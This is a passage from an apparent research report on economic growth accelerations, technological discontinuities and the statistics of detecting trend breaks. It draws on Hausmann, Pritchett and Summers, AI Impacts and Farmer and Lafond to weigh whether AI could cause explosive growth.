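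Jong-A-Pin also compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries, and found that reforms tended to come before accelerations. The finding weakens when the analysis controls for the terms of trade or financial liberalisation, because countries with missing data drop out. Controlling for financial liberalisation excludes Taiwan and Uganda, among others, and both had reformed just before their growth accelerated. The evidence for reform thus depends on a handful of countries. The evidence linking regime change to accelerations is even weaker. Jong-A-Pin and Jakob de Haan argued that an error in the original dataset had produced that link.

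Peruzzi and Terzi (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Growth Accelerations Strategies*. They took 135 accelerations between 1962 and 2002 from a database based on structural breaks, which are dates when a country's average growth changes. They checked 14 possible causes, including inflation, trade rules and investment, for unusually large changes in the take-off year or the two years before it. Deep recessions and major policy changes often preceded a take-off, but the same changes also often happened without one. When Peruzzi and Terzi allowed for this, no combination of policies was clearly best. Making many changes at once improved the odds of a take-off only slightly.

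These studies differ more on dates and causes than on totals, but the choice of break test can also affect the totals. In *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2008) applied their own test to 140 countries. It found 139 upward breaks with a minimum of five years between breaks, and 76 with a minimum of eight. A standard test on the same data found only 74 and 64 breaks, including slowdowns.

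The methods also disagree on well-studied countries. Hausmann and colleagues date India's acceleration to 1982. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, date it to 1993 and identify a second in 2002.

A more serious problem is that many accelerations are recoveries, or happen when other countries are also growing fast. Pritchett, in *Institutions, growth accelerations and growth collapses*, counts 153 accelerations and 161 slowdowns in 125 countries. In 84 of the accelerations, income started more than 15% below an earlier peak, and in 39 of those it never regained that peak. Pritchett also estimated each country's expected growth from its income, its past growth and how similar countries fared at the time. Ghana sped up to 4.1% a year after 2002, but its expected rate was 4.2%, so the acceleration left it slightly poorer than expected. Thirty other accelerations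 also fell short of expected growth.

Excluding recoveries, only 17 accelerations, in 15 countries, left income at least 50% above its expected level. Over about sixty years of data, that works out to a 2 or 3% chance per country per decade, about a tenth of the rate that the filter gives. Eleven of the 17 were in East and South-East Asia.

### How long fast growth lasts

Of the 83 accelerations, 69 have enough later data to show whether fast growth lasted. In the decade after the first eight years, growth averaged at least 2% a year in 37, was positive but slower in 16, and was negative in 16. Since a country has a 24% chance of starting an acceleration in a given decade, its chance of starting one that is followed by another decade of growth of at least 2% a year is about 13% (24% × 37/69).

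According to Hausmann and colleagues, growth accelerations that followed broad economic reform were more likely to last, while those that followed a jump in export prices tended to fade. These effects are small compared with what their model leaves unexplained.

Berg and colleagues, then at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied duration directly. They defined a growth spell as a period that begins with an upward break and has average growth of at least 2% a year. It ends when a downward break takes growth below 2%, or when the data end. Slides that they presented two years earlier, Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2006), also titled *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, give average lengths for spells of at least eight years:

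| Region | Average length | Share lasting over 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 24.8 years | 60% |
| Emerging Asia | 25.0 years | 63% |
| Latin America | 14.7 years | 33% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 13.6 years | 22% |

The true averages are higher, because some spells were still going when the data ended. Growth spells started often enough in Africa and Latin America, but they ended sooner. Spells tended to last longer in countries with more equal incomes, freer trade and stable prices, and in those that became more democratic during the spell. A one-point rise in the Gini index of inequality, which runs from 0 to 100, was associated with a 4 to 12% higher risk that a spell would end. That range comes from samples of 29 to 81 spells, too few for a precise estimate.

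Very fast growth is even less durable. Pritchett and Summers found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next, with a correlation of 0.24 to 0.36 between neighbouring decades. A country that grows 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade will probably grow about 1.5 points faster than average in the next. This is regression to the mean, which happens whenever an extreme result is partly due to temporary conditions. Pritchett and Summers expected fast growth to slow mainly "because that is what rapid growth does", and were less sure of the cause.

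They identified 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median length was nine years, only one more than the minimum that their method allowed. By 2010, 21 of the episodes had ended, 19 of them in slower growth. Median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year, about the world average. Some of the best-known cases show how much the endings varied:

| Country | Fast period | Growth a year | Growth a year afterwards |
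|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 6.3%, then 8.4% from 1982 | 4.4% |
| China | 1977–2010 | 7.6%, then 8.6% from 1991 | still fast when the data end |
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Ireland | 1987–2002 | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Gabon | 1968–1976 | 9.3% | −2.7% |
| Jordan | 1974–1982 | 8.2% | −4.4% |

The East Asian economies grew for unusually long periods, and most of them slowed unusually gradually. Pritchett estimates that Taiwan's income in 1994 was more than five times what its earlier record suggested. Forecasters who use East Asia as the model for a new acceleration are choosing the most successful cases. The typical case looks more like Brazil, where income per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years.

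Even the successes slowed eventually, as standard theory predicts for catch-up growth. A poor country can grow much faster than richer ones for a while by importing machines and methods they have already developed, but as the gap closes there is less left to copy. In the textbook model that Hausmann and colleagues describe, better policies or institutions raise growth for a time, after which growth returns to its old rate at a higher level of income. On a chart covering two centuries, such a catch-up appears as a jump in the level of income, spread over several decades.

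### The steady 2% at the frontier

A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so its growth depends on new inventions and on how quickly firms adopt them. This growth has been remarkably steady. Pritchett finds that growth in most of today's rich countries sped up to about 2% a year during the nineteenth century. Apart from the Great Depression and the Second World War, nearly all of them stayed close to that rate from 1870 to 2003, long enough to multiply income about fourteenfold. The United States is the usual example, and Denmark is an extreme one. Pritchett and Summers show that extending Denmark's 1890–1916 growth rate to 2010 would have predicted its income that year to within about 1%.

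Growth has been much less stable in poorer countries. Pritchett compared growth in each country's best ten years since 1950 with growth in its worst ten. The two rates differ by 2.8 percentage points in the United States and by 7.1 in the median country outside the richest fifth.

Growth looks steady partly because of how people pick the countries. Pritchett and Summers note that Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890 but is missing from lists of leading economies because it failed to keep growing. This kind of selection hides collapses, but a rich country that had moved permanently to 4% growth would still be on the list, probably at the top.

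The filter finds a few accelerations in rich countries. The chance of an acceleration starting in a given year was 2.0% in the richest quarter of the sample and 3.4% in the poorest, a smaller gap than steady 2% growth would suggest. But the richest quarter of 110 countries includes many that were well behind the frontier, such as Spain and Japan, which took off in the late 1950s. That period ended in the 1970s, when break tests by Berg and colleagues show 23 downward breaks among 37 industrial economies.

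Hausmann and colleagues' list includes the United States, where growth accelerated in 1961 from 0.9% to 3.9% a year. They class the acceleration as sustained because growth stayed above 2% in the decade after the first eight years, but 2% is the normal rate for the United States. The episode passed their filter because a boom followed a slow stretch, with growth averaging 2.4% across the two. A growth threshold of 4% would have excluded it. Pritchett and Summers, who look for changes in growth over the whole record, find no break in the United States or France.

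In Pritchett's data, Britain's growth sped up in 1981 and stayed higher until 2002, by which time income was 43% above its expected level, or about 1.7 extra percentage points of growth a year. But British incomes were well below American ones in 1981, so at least part of the extra growth was also catching up.

The US has had no lasting acceleration in about fifteen decades since 1870, leaving aside the last few years, which are too recent for an eight-year test. If the chance had been 24% a decade, as for countries in general, the probability of seeing none in that time would have been below 2%. If the chance had been 5% a decade, the probability would have been 46%. This suggests that accelerations are much rarer at the frontier, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. Other rich countries add little information because they use the same technology and so aren't independent trials.

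Over those 150 years the United States adopted electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers. Each changed daily life and spread through most of the economy, but none visibly raised growth above 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider this one of the general arguments against an AI-driven acceleration. If AI is a similar technology, the prior probability that it will cause explosive growth is low.

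Electricity and engines may still have kept growth from slowing. Railways and steam power added less growth as they matured, and without newer technologies to replace them, growth might have fallen below 2%. National growth can stay steady even when many industries speed up sharply, if others slow down at the same time. A new technology raises the national growth rate only if it adds more growth than older ones are losing.

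### More researchers for the same growth

The main objection to treating 2% as a law is that it took a growing research effort to maintain it. Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review at the research group Epoch AI, use an equation in which productivity growth depends on research:

growth rate of A = c × I^λ / A^φ

Here A is productivity, I is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. For growth to stay constant, I^λ has to rise as fast as A^φ, which means

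growth rate of I = (φ/λ) × growth rate of A

Erdil and Besiroglu use a λ/φ of about 0.32 for the US economy, taken from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research has to grow by about 3.1% a year for productivity to grow by 1% a year, and almost ninefold each time productivity doubles.

On this account, frontier growth was steady because countries put more people and money into research, which roughly offset ideas becoming harder to find. If research stopped growing, productivity growth would gradually fade. If research grew ten times as fast, at 31% a year, productivity growth could eventually settle at around 10% instead of 1%. A workforce of AI systems might sustain that rate of expansion, which no human workforce could do for long.

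A very large expansion of research over many decades did not speed up frontier growth at all, so sceptics can argue from the same equation that AI would have to expand research much faster than ever before, and keep doing so, to raise the growth rate. The 0.32 is also a single estimate for one country. Erdil and Besiroglu think theories of this type fit the historical record fairly well, but they give some weight to others in which institutions matter more than the number of researchers.

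### Which past cases AI resembles

In national records, accelerations are common in catch-up growth but almost absent at the frontier. Under the standard filter, the base rate for catch-up growth is roughly one acceleration per four countries each decade, though large ones are perhaps a tenth as common. AI could help poorer countries copy richer ones more quickly, which would count as catch-up growth. This could raise world growth for decades while growth at the frontier stayed at 2%.

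The natural comparison for an acceleration at the frontier is with electricity, cars and computers. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this comparison for technologies in general, and would not expect even cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can do most or all human work at low cost, because an economy could then invest its output in more workers as well as more machines. With such AI, explosive growth has a substantial chance in almost every standard growth model. The closest precedent would be the world economy before about 1960, when more output still led to more people.

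The exception applies only if its condition is met. AI that takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people resembles the computer, which also automated a great deal of work. The exception also rests more on theory than on experience, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they are applying growth models under conditions in which no one has been able to test them.

The national records contain no example of explosive growth under any of these headings. Apart from the disputed figure for Haiti, the fastest of the 83 accelerations was Botswana's, at 11.7% a year from 1969. China's income per person grew by just under 10% a year between 2000 and 2010, even though the country had decades of foreign technology to copy.

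## Performance records of individual technologies

The richest economies kept growing at about 2% a year as they adopted electricity, cars and computers, but the prices and performance of those technologies changed much faster. Records of individual technologies also provide far more cases than national accounts, including many sudden jumps and some lasting accelerations. In the broadest samples, though, most technologies improve at a steady percentage rate for decades.

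### The search for jumps

AI Impacts built its collection by looking for abrupt change. AI Impacts (2019) lists about ninety suggestions, which came from personal contacts, questions on Facebook and Quora, a public bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. Around fifty still needed a full investigation. The researchers chose among them without a formal procedure, because they wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they occur.

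The researchers measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. They treated that trend as linear or exponential, whichever seemed to fit, and could start a new trend once the pace of progress had clearly changed. Many old data series are sparse or erratic, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend.

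The totals differ slightly between versions of the project. On the current version of its main page, AI Impacts reports 38 trends:

| | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years | Clear jumps over 10 years | Clear jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

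The 14 jumps in the last column come from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

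The 32% is an upper bound because of how the researchers chose their cases. Even in this sample, jumps this large and clear made up only 14% of the progress in an average trend.

### Nuclear weapons and the choice of measure

According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), the best explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power over about a thousand years. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and so 2,250 times as powerful as the previous best explosives. That is another 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace.

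AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. If we instead assume earlier progress was linear, the round numbers above give a jump of 3 million years. The jump is enormous on any reasonable assumption, but its exact size in years means little.

Nuclear weapons also kept improving quickly for a while. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful per kilogram as TNT by 1960, so power per kilogram had doubled about every 18 months since 1945. But another decade at that pace would have required more energy per kilogram than nuclear fuel contains.

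There is no clear jump if we measure cost instead of weight. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton, and the same explosive energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the conventional figures cover only the explosive material.

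AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones. The rest of the collection fits this explanation. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in the other 22. Total economic output is a far broader measure than any single product feature, so jumps in features are weak evidence that output could jump.

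A technology can set a record that applies only to a narrow task, as the first transatlantic telegraph did in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* equates the advance to 2,085 years of progress for a 140-character message. But the cable took about 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after six weeks, and its replacement came eight years later.

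Some jumps were predictable because they happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't fly far enough to compete with them. When planes first crossed the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, they had improved enough to do it about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The same thing happened with missiles in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so Grace argues that anyone following the steady rise in rocket speeds could have forecast the jump.

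### Penicillin and the jump that wasn't there

*Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 equal to even ten years of progress on the existing trend. Penicillin usually gets the credit for the rapid decline of syphilis. Doctors first gave it to a patient in 1941, and American companies began mass-producing it between 1942 and 1944. But the largest departure from the trend was a drop equal to five years of progress around 1940, two years before the United States had made enough penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis had started in 1938, but AI Impacts could not fully explain the timing of the drop.

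Penicillin's main advantage in treating syphilis was that patients could tolerate it. The older treatment with arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of those who completed it, but it took about a year and had serious side effects. Perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. A course of penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it. The older drugs had been a huge improvement on mercury, which killed many patients, so progress was already rapid when penicillin arrived.

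Several other famous inventions left no jump in the measures the project checked. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no jump of more than ten years' progress in the capacity of communication links between 1840 and 2015, despite the arrival of radio and optical fibre. AI Impacts later added a notice warning of uncorrected errors in that case study, but thinks they are unlikely to change the conclusion. The two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, also had no jump of that size.

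### Ships and the shape of the earlier trend

The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the growth rate of warships had been rising, so that their size followed a curve close to a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

The hyperbola reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s. Grace found that little seems to have happened for a while after that, and that it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern, which had lost money for years. World population also left its hyperbolic curve a century later, but the growth in ship size stalled almost at once.

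The forecaster Nuño Sempere had the same problem with the time needed to travel around the world. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the improvement in 1870, when travellers could combine steamships and trains, equals 740 years of progress if measured in days saved and 1,986 years if measured in percentage reductions. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are 1 year and 27.5 years. Only the 27.5-year figure would count as a jump under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

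### Sempere's survey and the disputed base rate

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. The survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, relies mostly on judgements from reading each technology's Wikipedia entry. Sempere concluded that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps were big, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps.

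To compare this with AI Impacts' figures, Sempere assumed that closer study would confirm about a third of the big jumps as large and clear. That leaves four in 50, or 8%. The assumption comes from AI Impacts' 32%, so the two estimates are not independent.

In the comments, a researcher from AI Impacts noted that the project had already studied seven of the twelve technologies that Sempere linked to big jumps, and had confirmed big jumps in three. Applying that share to all twelve gives about five in 50, or 10%. With only seven cases, a 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 10% to 82%, so the base rate could be from about 2% to 20%.

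The researcher also objected that some of the Wikipedia headings are very broad. Robotics, for example, covers many separate technologies, and a jump in any one of them could be enough to count as a jump for the whole field. If so, the rate for a single technology would be much lower. Sempere divided the list into broad and narrow headings and found big jumps in 24% of each, which is some evidence against the objection, though the groups are small.

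Another commenter objected that almost any development looks gradual in hindsight if you dig enough, and that what matters is whether it took people by surprise. Sempere replied that the survey did count such cases. Sempere classed radar as a big jump, for example, because although it went through several versions during the Second World War, it improved quickly enough to make German submarines much less effective.

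These percentages describe the whole history of a technology, which can be centuries long. Excluding printing, the technologies with big jumps had their first one an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. If we treat this as a constant chance of a little over 1% a year, a technology picked at random has about a 2.5% chance of a big jump in a given decade, and about a 1% chance of one that is large and clear. AI Impacts' average across its trends also works out to about 1% a decade. Sempere raised the lifetime figure for AI to about 30%, based on judgement.

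### Jumps that changed the rate of progress

Most of these events were level jumps, which are not direct evidence of how often growth speeds up for good. Grace counted rate changes separately and found at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. Some of the overlap may be automatic, because the first result of a much faster trend often looks like a jump above the old one.

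AI Impacts gives these examples:

| Measure | Associated development | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | New ceramic materials | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
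| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, then lasers | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year |

Some of these accelerations lasted. The intensity of the light sources grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, which multiplied it by about a billion billion. Others ended quickly. Ten years at the jet cars' pace would have added 1,640 mph to the land speed record, but the current record, set in 1997, is 763 mph. The official airspeed record for jets has stood since 1976.

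Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change. Some of those changes lasted only a few years, so 15 of 38 is again an upper bound on the share with a true hockey stick.

### Steady improvement in the cost records

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute compiled the Performance Curve Database from whatever technologies they could find enough data for, so the selection does not favor abrupt change. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used the database to compare six formulas for how the cost of a technology falls. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years, and measured the errors. Their 62 data series covered products from transistors to beer and ran for 10 to 39 years.

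The best-known formula generalises Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The general version holds that the cost c of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

c = c₀e^(−mt)

Its main rival is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production in the 1930s. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production x doubles:

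c = Bx^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. They perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If production grows at rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a constant rate m = wg, just as Moore's law does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up test, found that forecasts from the two laws nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

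Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions for what happens when production speeds up. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. If production doubles every five years, costs fall by about 4% a year. If it starts doubling every two years, Wright's law implies they will fall by about 11% a year, even without an unusual discovery. Under Moore's law, they keep falling by about 4% a year. Because production grew so steadily in most of the data, the tests can't show which prediction is right.

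Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether improvement rates stay constant. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

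τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. For a ten-year forecast, using five past changes gives 10 + 20 = 30, while using 16 gives 10 + 6.25 = 16.25. More history should therefore cut the squared error almost in half, but only if the underlying rate is stable. If rates often changed for good, older data would be misleading and could make the forecast worse.

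In the actual data, using more history improved the forecasts about as much as the formula predicts, and the longest window in the main test, 16 years, worked best. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of the series contain clear structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. Over longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, whereas frequent accelerations would have made it faster than forecast. The shortfall is statistically detectable only at horizons beyond 11 years, where data are scarce.

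The forecasts were still far from precise. Fast or slow improvement tended to persist from one year to the next, which made the squared errors roughly twice as large as they would have been if the yearly shocks were independent.

The database is also biased against hockey sticks. Many of its series cover only 15 or 20 years, and a technology usually enters the record after it has become a product. Dropping the 13 technologies without clear improvement also removed any that were still in a long flat stretch before a take-off. Over longer periods, steady rates are less certain even for computers. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

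### Fast technologies replacing slow ones

Technologies improve at very different rates. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar panels, 39% for transistors and 44% for hard disks. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites work by Christopher Magee and colleagues, which found that performance improved by 3.1% to 65% a year, depending on the field, and that each field's rate stayed roughly constant over time.

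This helps explain why the cost records are steady even though AI Impacts found bends in its trends. The cost records mostly follow a single technology, while many of AI Impacts' trends follow a task, such as crossing the Atlantic, whatever technology people use for it. If a fast-improving technology overtakes a slow one, progress on the task speeds up even though neither technology's own rate of improvement has changed. Hanson's model of the world economy works in the same way. Anyone tracking the newer technology while it is still behind may see the acceleration coming years in advance.

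DNA sequencing is the best-known recent example. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 35% a year between September 2001 and October 2007, from about $95 million to $7.1 million. Sequencing centres then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell 82% a year, to about $7,700 in October 2011. At that point sequencing was about 12 years ahead of its old trend, and its cost record looked like a hockey stick.

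The decline then slowed. The cost fell to about $525 by May 2022, an average drop of 22% a year since 2011, which was slower than before the switch. The lead over the old trend had shrunk to less than eight years. So far, the switch is therefore a level jump, and by 2022 the jump was too small to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

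## The statistics of spotting an acceleration

People who study records such as DNA sequencing costs may want to date an acceleration long past, recognise one under way, or predict one before it starts. Statisticians have good tools for dating past accelerations. Recognising one under way is harder because there are few data after the bend, and people trying to predict one have no such data.

### Dating a past acceleration

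Testing for a structural break, or change in average growth, is simple if the researcher chose the date before looking at the data. The researcher averages growth before and after that date and calculates

F = (difference between the averages / standard error of the difference)²

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. An F of about 3.8 corresponds to a difference of nearly two standard errors. If nothing changed, F would exceed that value only 5% of the time.

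Usually nobody knows the date of a break in advance. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, showed how to test every possible date and judge the largest F. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so it needs a higher threshold than a single test does. Andrews's 2003 corrigendum sets that threshold at 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of a series, or about 2.9 standard errors. A researcher who searched all those dates but used the ordinary threshold would find a break in roughly a third of the series that have none. Picking 1973 because growth was visibly slower afterwards is also a search, even if the researcher then tests only that year.

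A long series may have several breaks, and five breaks in 150 years of data could fall in more than 500 million combinations of years. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews a method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron that makes the search manageable. The method finds the break dates that minimize the total squared errors around each segment's average. Because 150 years contain only 11,325 possible segments, a computer can fit each one once and then assemble the best combination. Researchers can also find the largest break, split the series there and repeat the search on each part. This shortcut works for average growth rates, but it can fail when the breaks are bends in a trend line, which is how accelerations appear on a logarithmic chart of output.

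Large breaks are easier to date than small ones. Adding years at either end of the series hardly helps, because only the years around a break contain much information about when it happened.

In his lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, the econometrician Bruce Hansen (2012) applied these tests to quarterly US GDP from 1960 to 2011. The largest test value was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72 for a model with seven coefficients. But the published thresholds assume a very long series. When Hansen simulated the test for the data at hand, values that high turned up by chance 10.6% of the time, so fifty years of good data did not settle whether there had been a break. The best estimate of the date was the end of 1980, with a 90% confidence interval from 1979 to 1982. A second method, designed to be reliable for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which is almost useless and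 excludes the best estimate.

### Breaks near the end of a series

Andrews's search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, because a few observations don't give a reliable average. In an annual record that starts in 1870, this excludes about the last 23 years, which is where a forecaster would look for a new acceleration. Hansen notes that the standard tests have little power there. Andrews later developed a separate test for the end of a sample. Hansen used it on the final three years of the GDP series and found no convincing signs of a change.

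Running the ordinary test again whenever new data arrive creates another problem, because each run can raise a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Successive tests on a growing series share most of their data, so the risk builds up more slowly, but Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that anyone who keeps testing for long enough is certain to find a break that doesn't exist. They designed tests for continuous monitoring that keep the total risk of a false alarm fixed. This makes the tests cautious, and according to Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009), in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, they are not very successful in practice at detecting real breaks in a single series.

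### How long recognition takes

A simple calculation shows how the wait depends on the size of the acceleration. Suppose annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average of n years then has a standard error of 2/√n. A rise of d points equals two standard errors when d = 4/√n, so

n = (4/d)²

By that date, the observed rise has only a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors, because random variation can push it up or down. Reaching an 80% chance takes about twice as long.

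| Growth rises from 2% to | Years for an even chance | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 64 | 129 |
| 3% | 16 | 32 |
| 4% | 4 | 8 |
| 6% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | First year | First year |

A rise in annual growth from 2% to 3% would take about 16 years to detect, even though it would eventually transform living standards. A rise to 10% would be four standard deviations above the old average and obvious in the first annual figures. Explosive growth of 20% would be nine standard deviations above the old average.

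The calculation assumes that the years are independent and that we know the old average exactly, but neither is true of real economies. If good years tend to follow good years, with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring years, the wait grows from 16 years to about 30. If the old average comes from only 50 years of data, the wait grows to 24 years. If that average comes from 16 years of data or fewer, a one-point rise never reaches two standard errors. If we also have to search for the date of the acceleration, the threshold rises to 2.9 standard errors, which by itself extends the wait to about 35 years.

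The same arithmetic applies to the country filter that Hausmann and colleagues used, which compares average growth over eight years with the average over the previous eight. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, the filter's minimum rise of 2 points is two standard errors. In a country where the standard deviation is 4 points, that rise is only one standard error, so chance alone would often produce it.

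Detecting an acceleration quickly does not show that it will last. A single year of 10% growth could be a one-time jump in output or a rebound from a slump. A second and third year at that pace would make both explanations less likely, but Pritchett and Summers found that growth above 6% a year typically lasted only about nine years.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose accelerations happen in 5% of cases, and a test catches 80% of them while giving a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are real accelerations and the test catches 40. It also gives 95 false alarms among the remaining 950. So only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are real.

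The test is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability from 5% to 30% and the absence of one lowers it to about 1%. But the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate. It would be 72% at a base rate of 24%, the chance per decade that the standard filter gives for countries in general, and 7% at a base rate of 1%.

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more accelerations. If it caught half of all accelerations and gave false alarms in 1% of cases with no acceleration, about 72% of its alarms would be real at the 5% base rate. For a modest acceleration, the usual way to get such a low false-alarm rate is to wait for more data.

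### Curves that agree until they diverge

Growth that changes gradually has no single break date, so forecasters often fit a curve to it. Suppose a quantity grows from 100 to 150 in ten years. The table gives an exponential, a hyperbola with b = 0.5 and two S-curves that all pass through those two values.

| Fitted curve | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
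| Hyperbola | 121 | 150 | 250 | 495 | 1,413 |
| Exponential | 122 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
| S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | 123 | 150 | 219 | 308 | 414 |
| S-curve, ceiling 300 | 124 | 150 | 200 | 240 | 267 |

In year 5 the highest and lowest curves differ by 2.5%, so measurement errors of a few percent would hide the difference. By year 40 they differ by a factor of five, and the hyperbola becomes infinite about 15 years later.

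The curves differ in how their growth rates change, and in the first decade those changes are small. Growth rises from 3.7% to 4.5% a year on the hyperbola. It falls from 4.2% to 3.9% on the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and from 4.6% to 3.5% on the S-curve with a ceiling of 300. If growth also varies by 2 points from year to year, ten years of data aren't enough to detect a shift of one point or less.

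John D. Cook ran a more realistic test in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), using simulated data from an S-curve with a known ceiling of 1. Each dataset had 16 points and a small random error. The fitting software failed to find an answer when the data stopped at or before the curve's midpoint. When the data continued until the curve reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the data continued to 95%. Adding more early points did not fix the failed fits, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces almost the same early curve.

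The errors also tend to run in one direction, with trends predicted to level off too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that fitted S-curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples of the same error in which the forecasters may not have fitted a formula. Forecasts of solar power repeatedly assumed that installations were about to level off, but installations kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to flatten, but they kept falling.

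People who fit hyperbolas can make the opposite mistake, as with von Foerster's curve for world population. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette later fitted similar curves to population and economic output, and both curves reached infinity in about 2052. Population growth was already slowing, which they interpreted as the start of a transition to a new regime.

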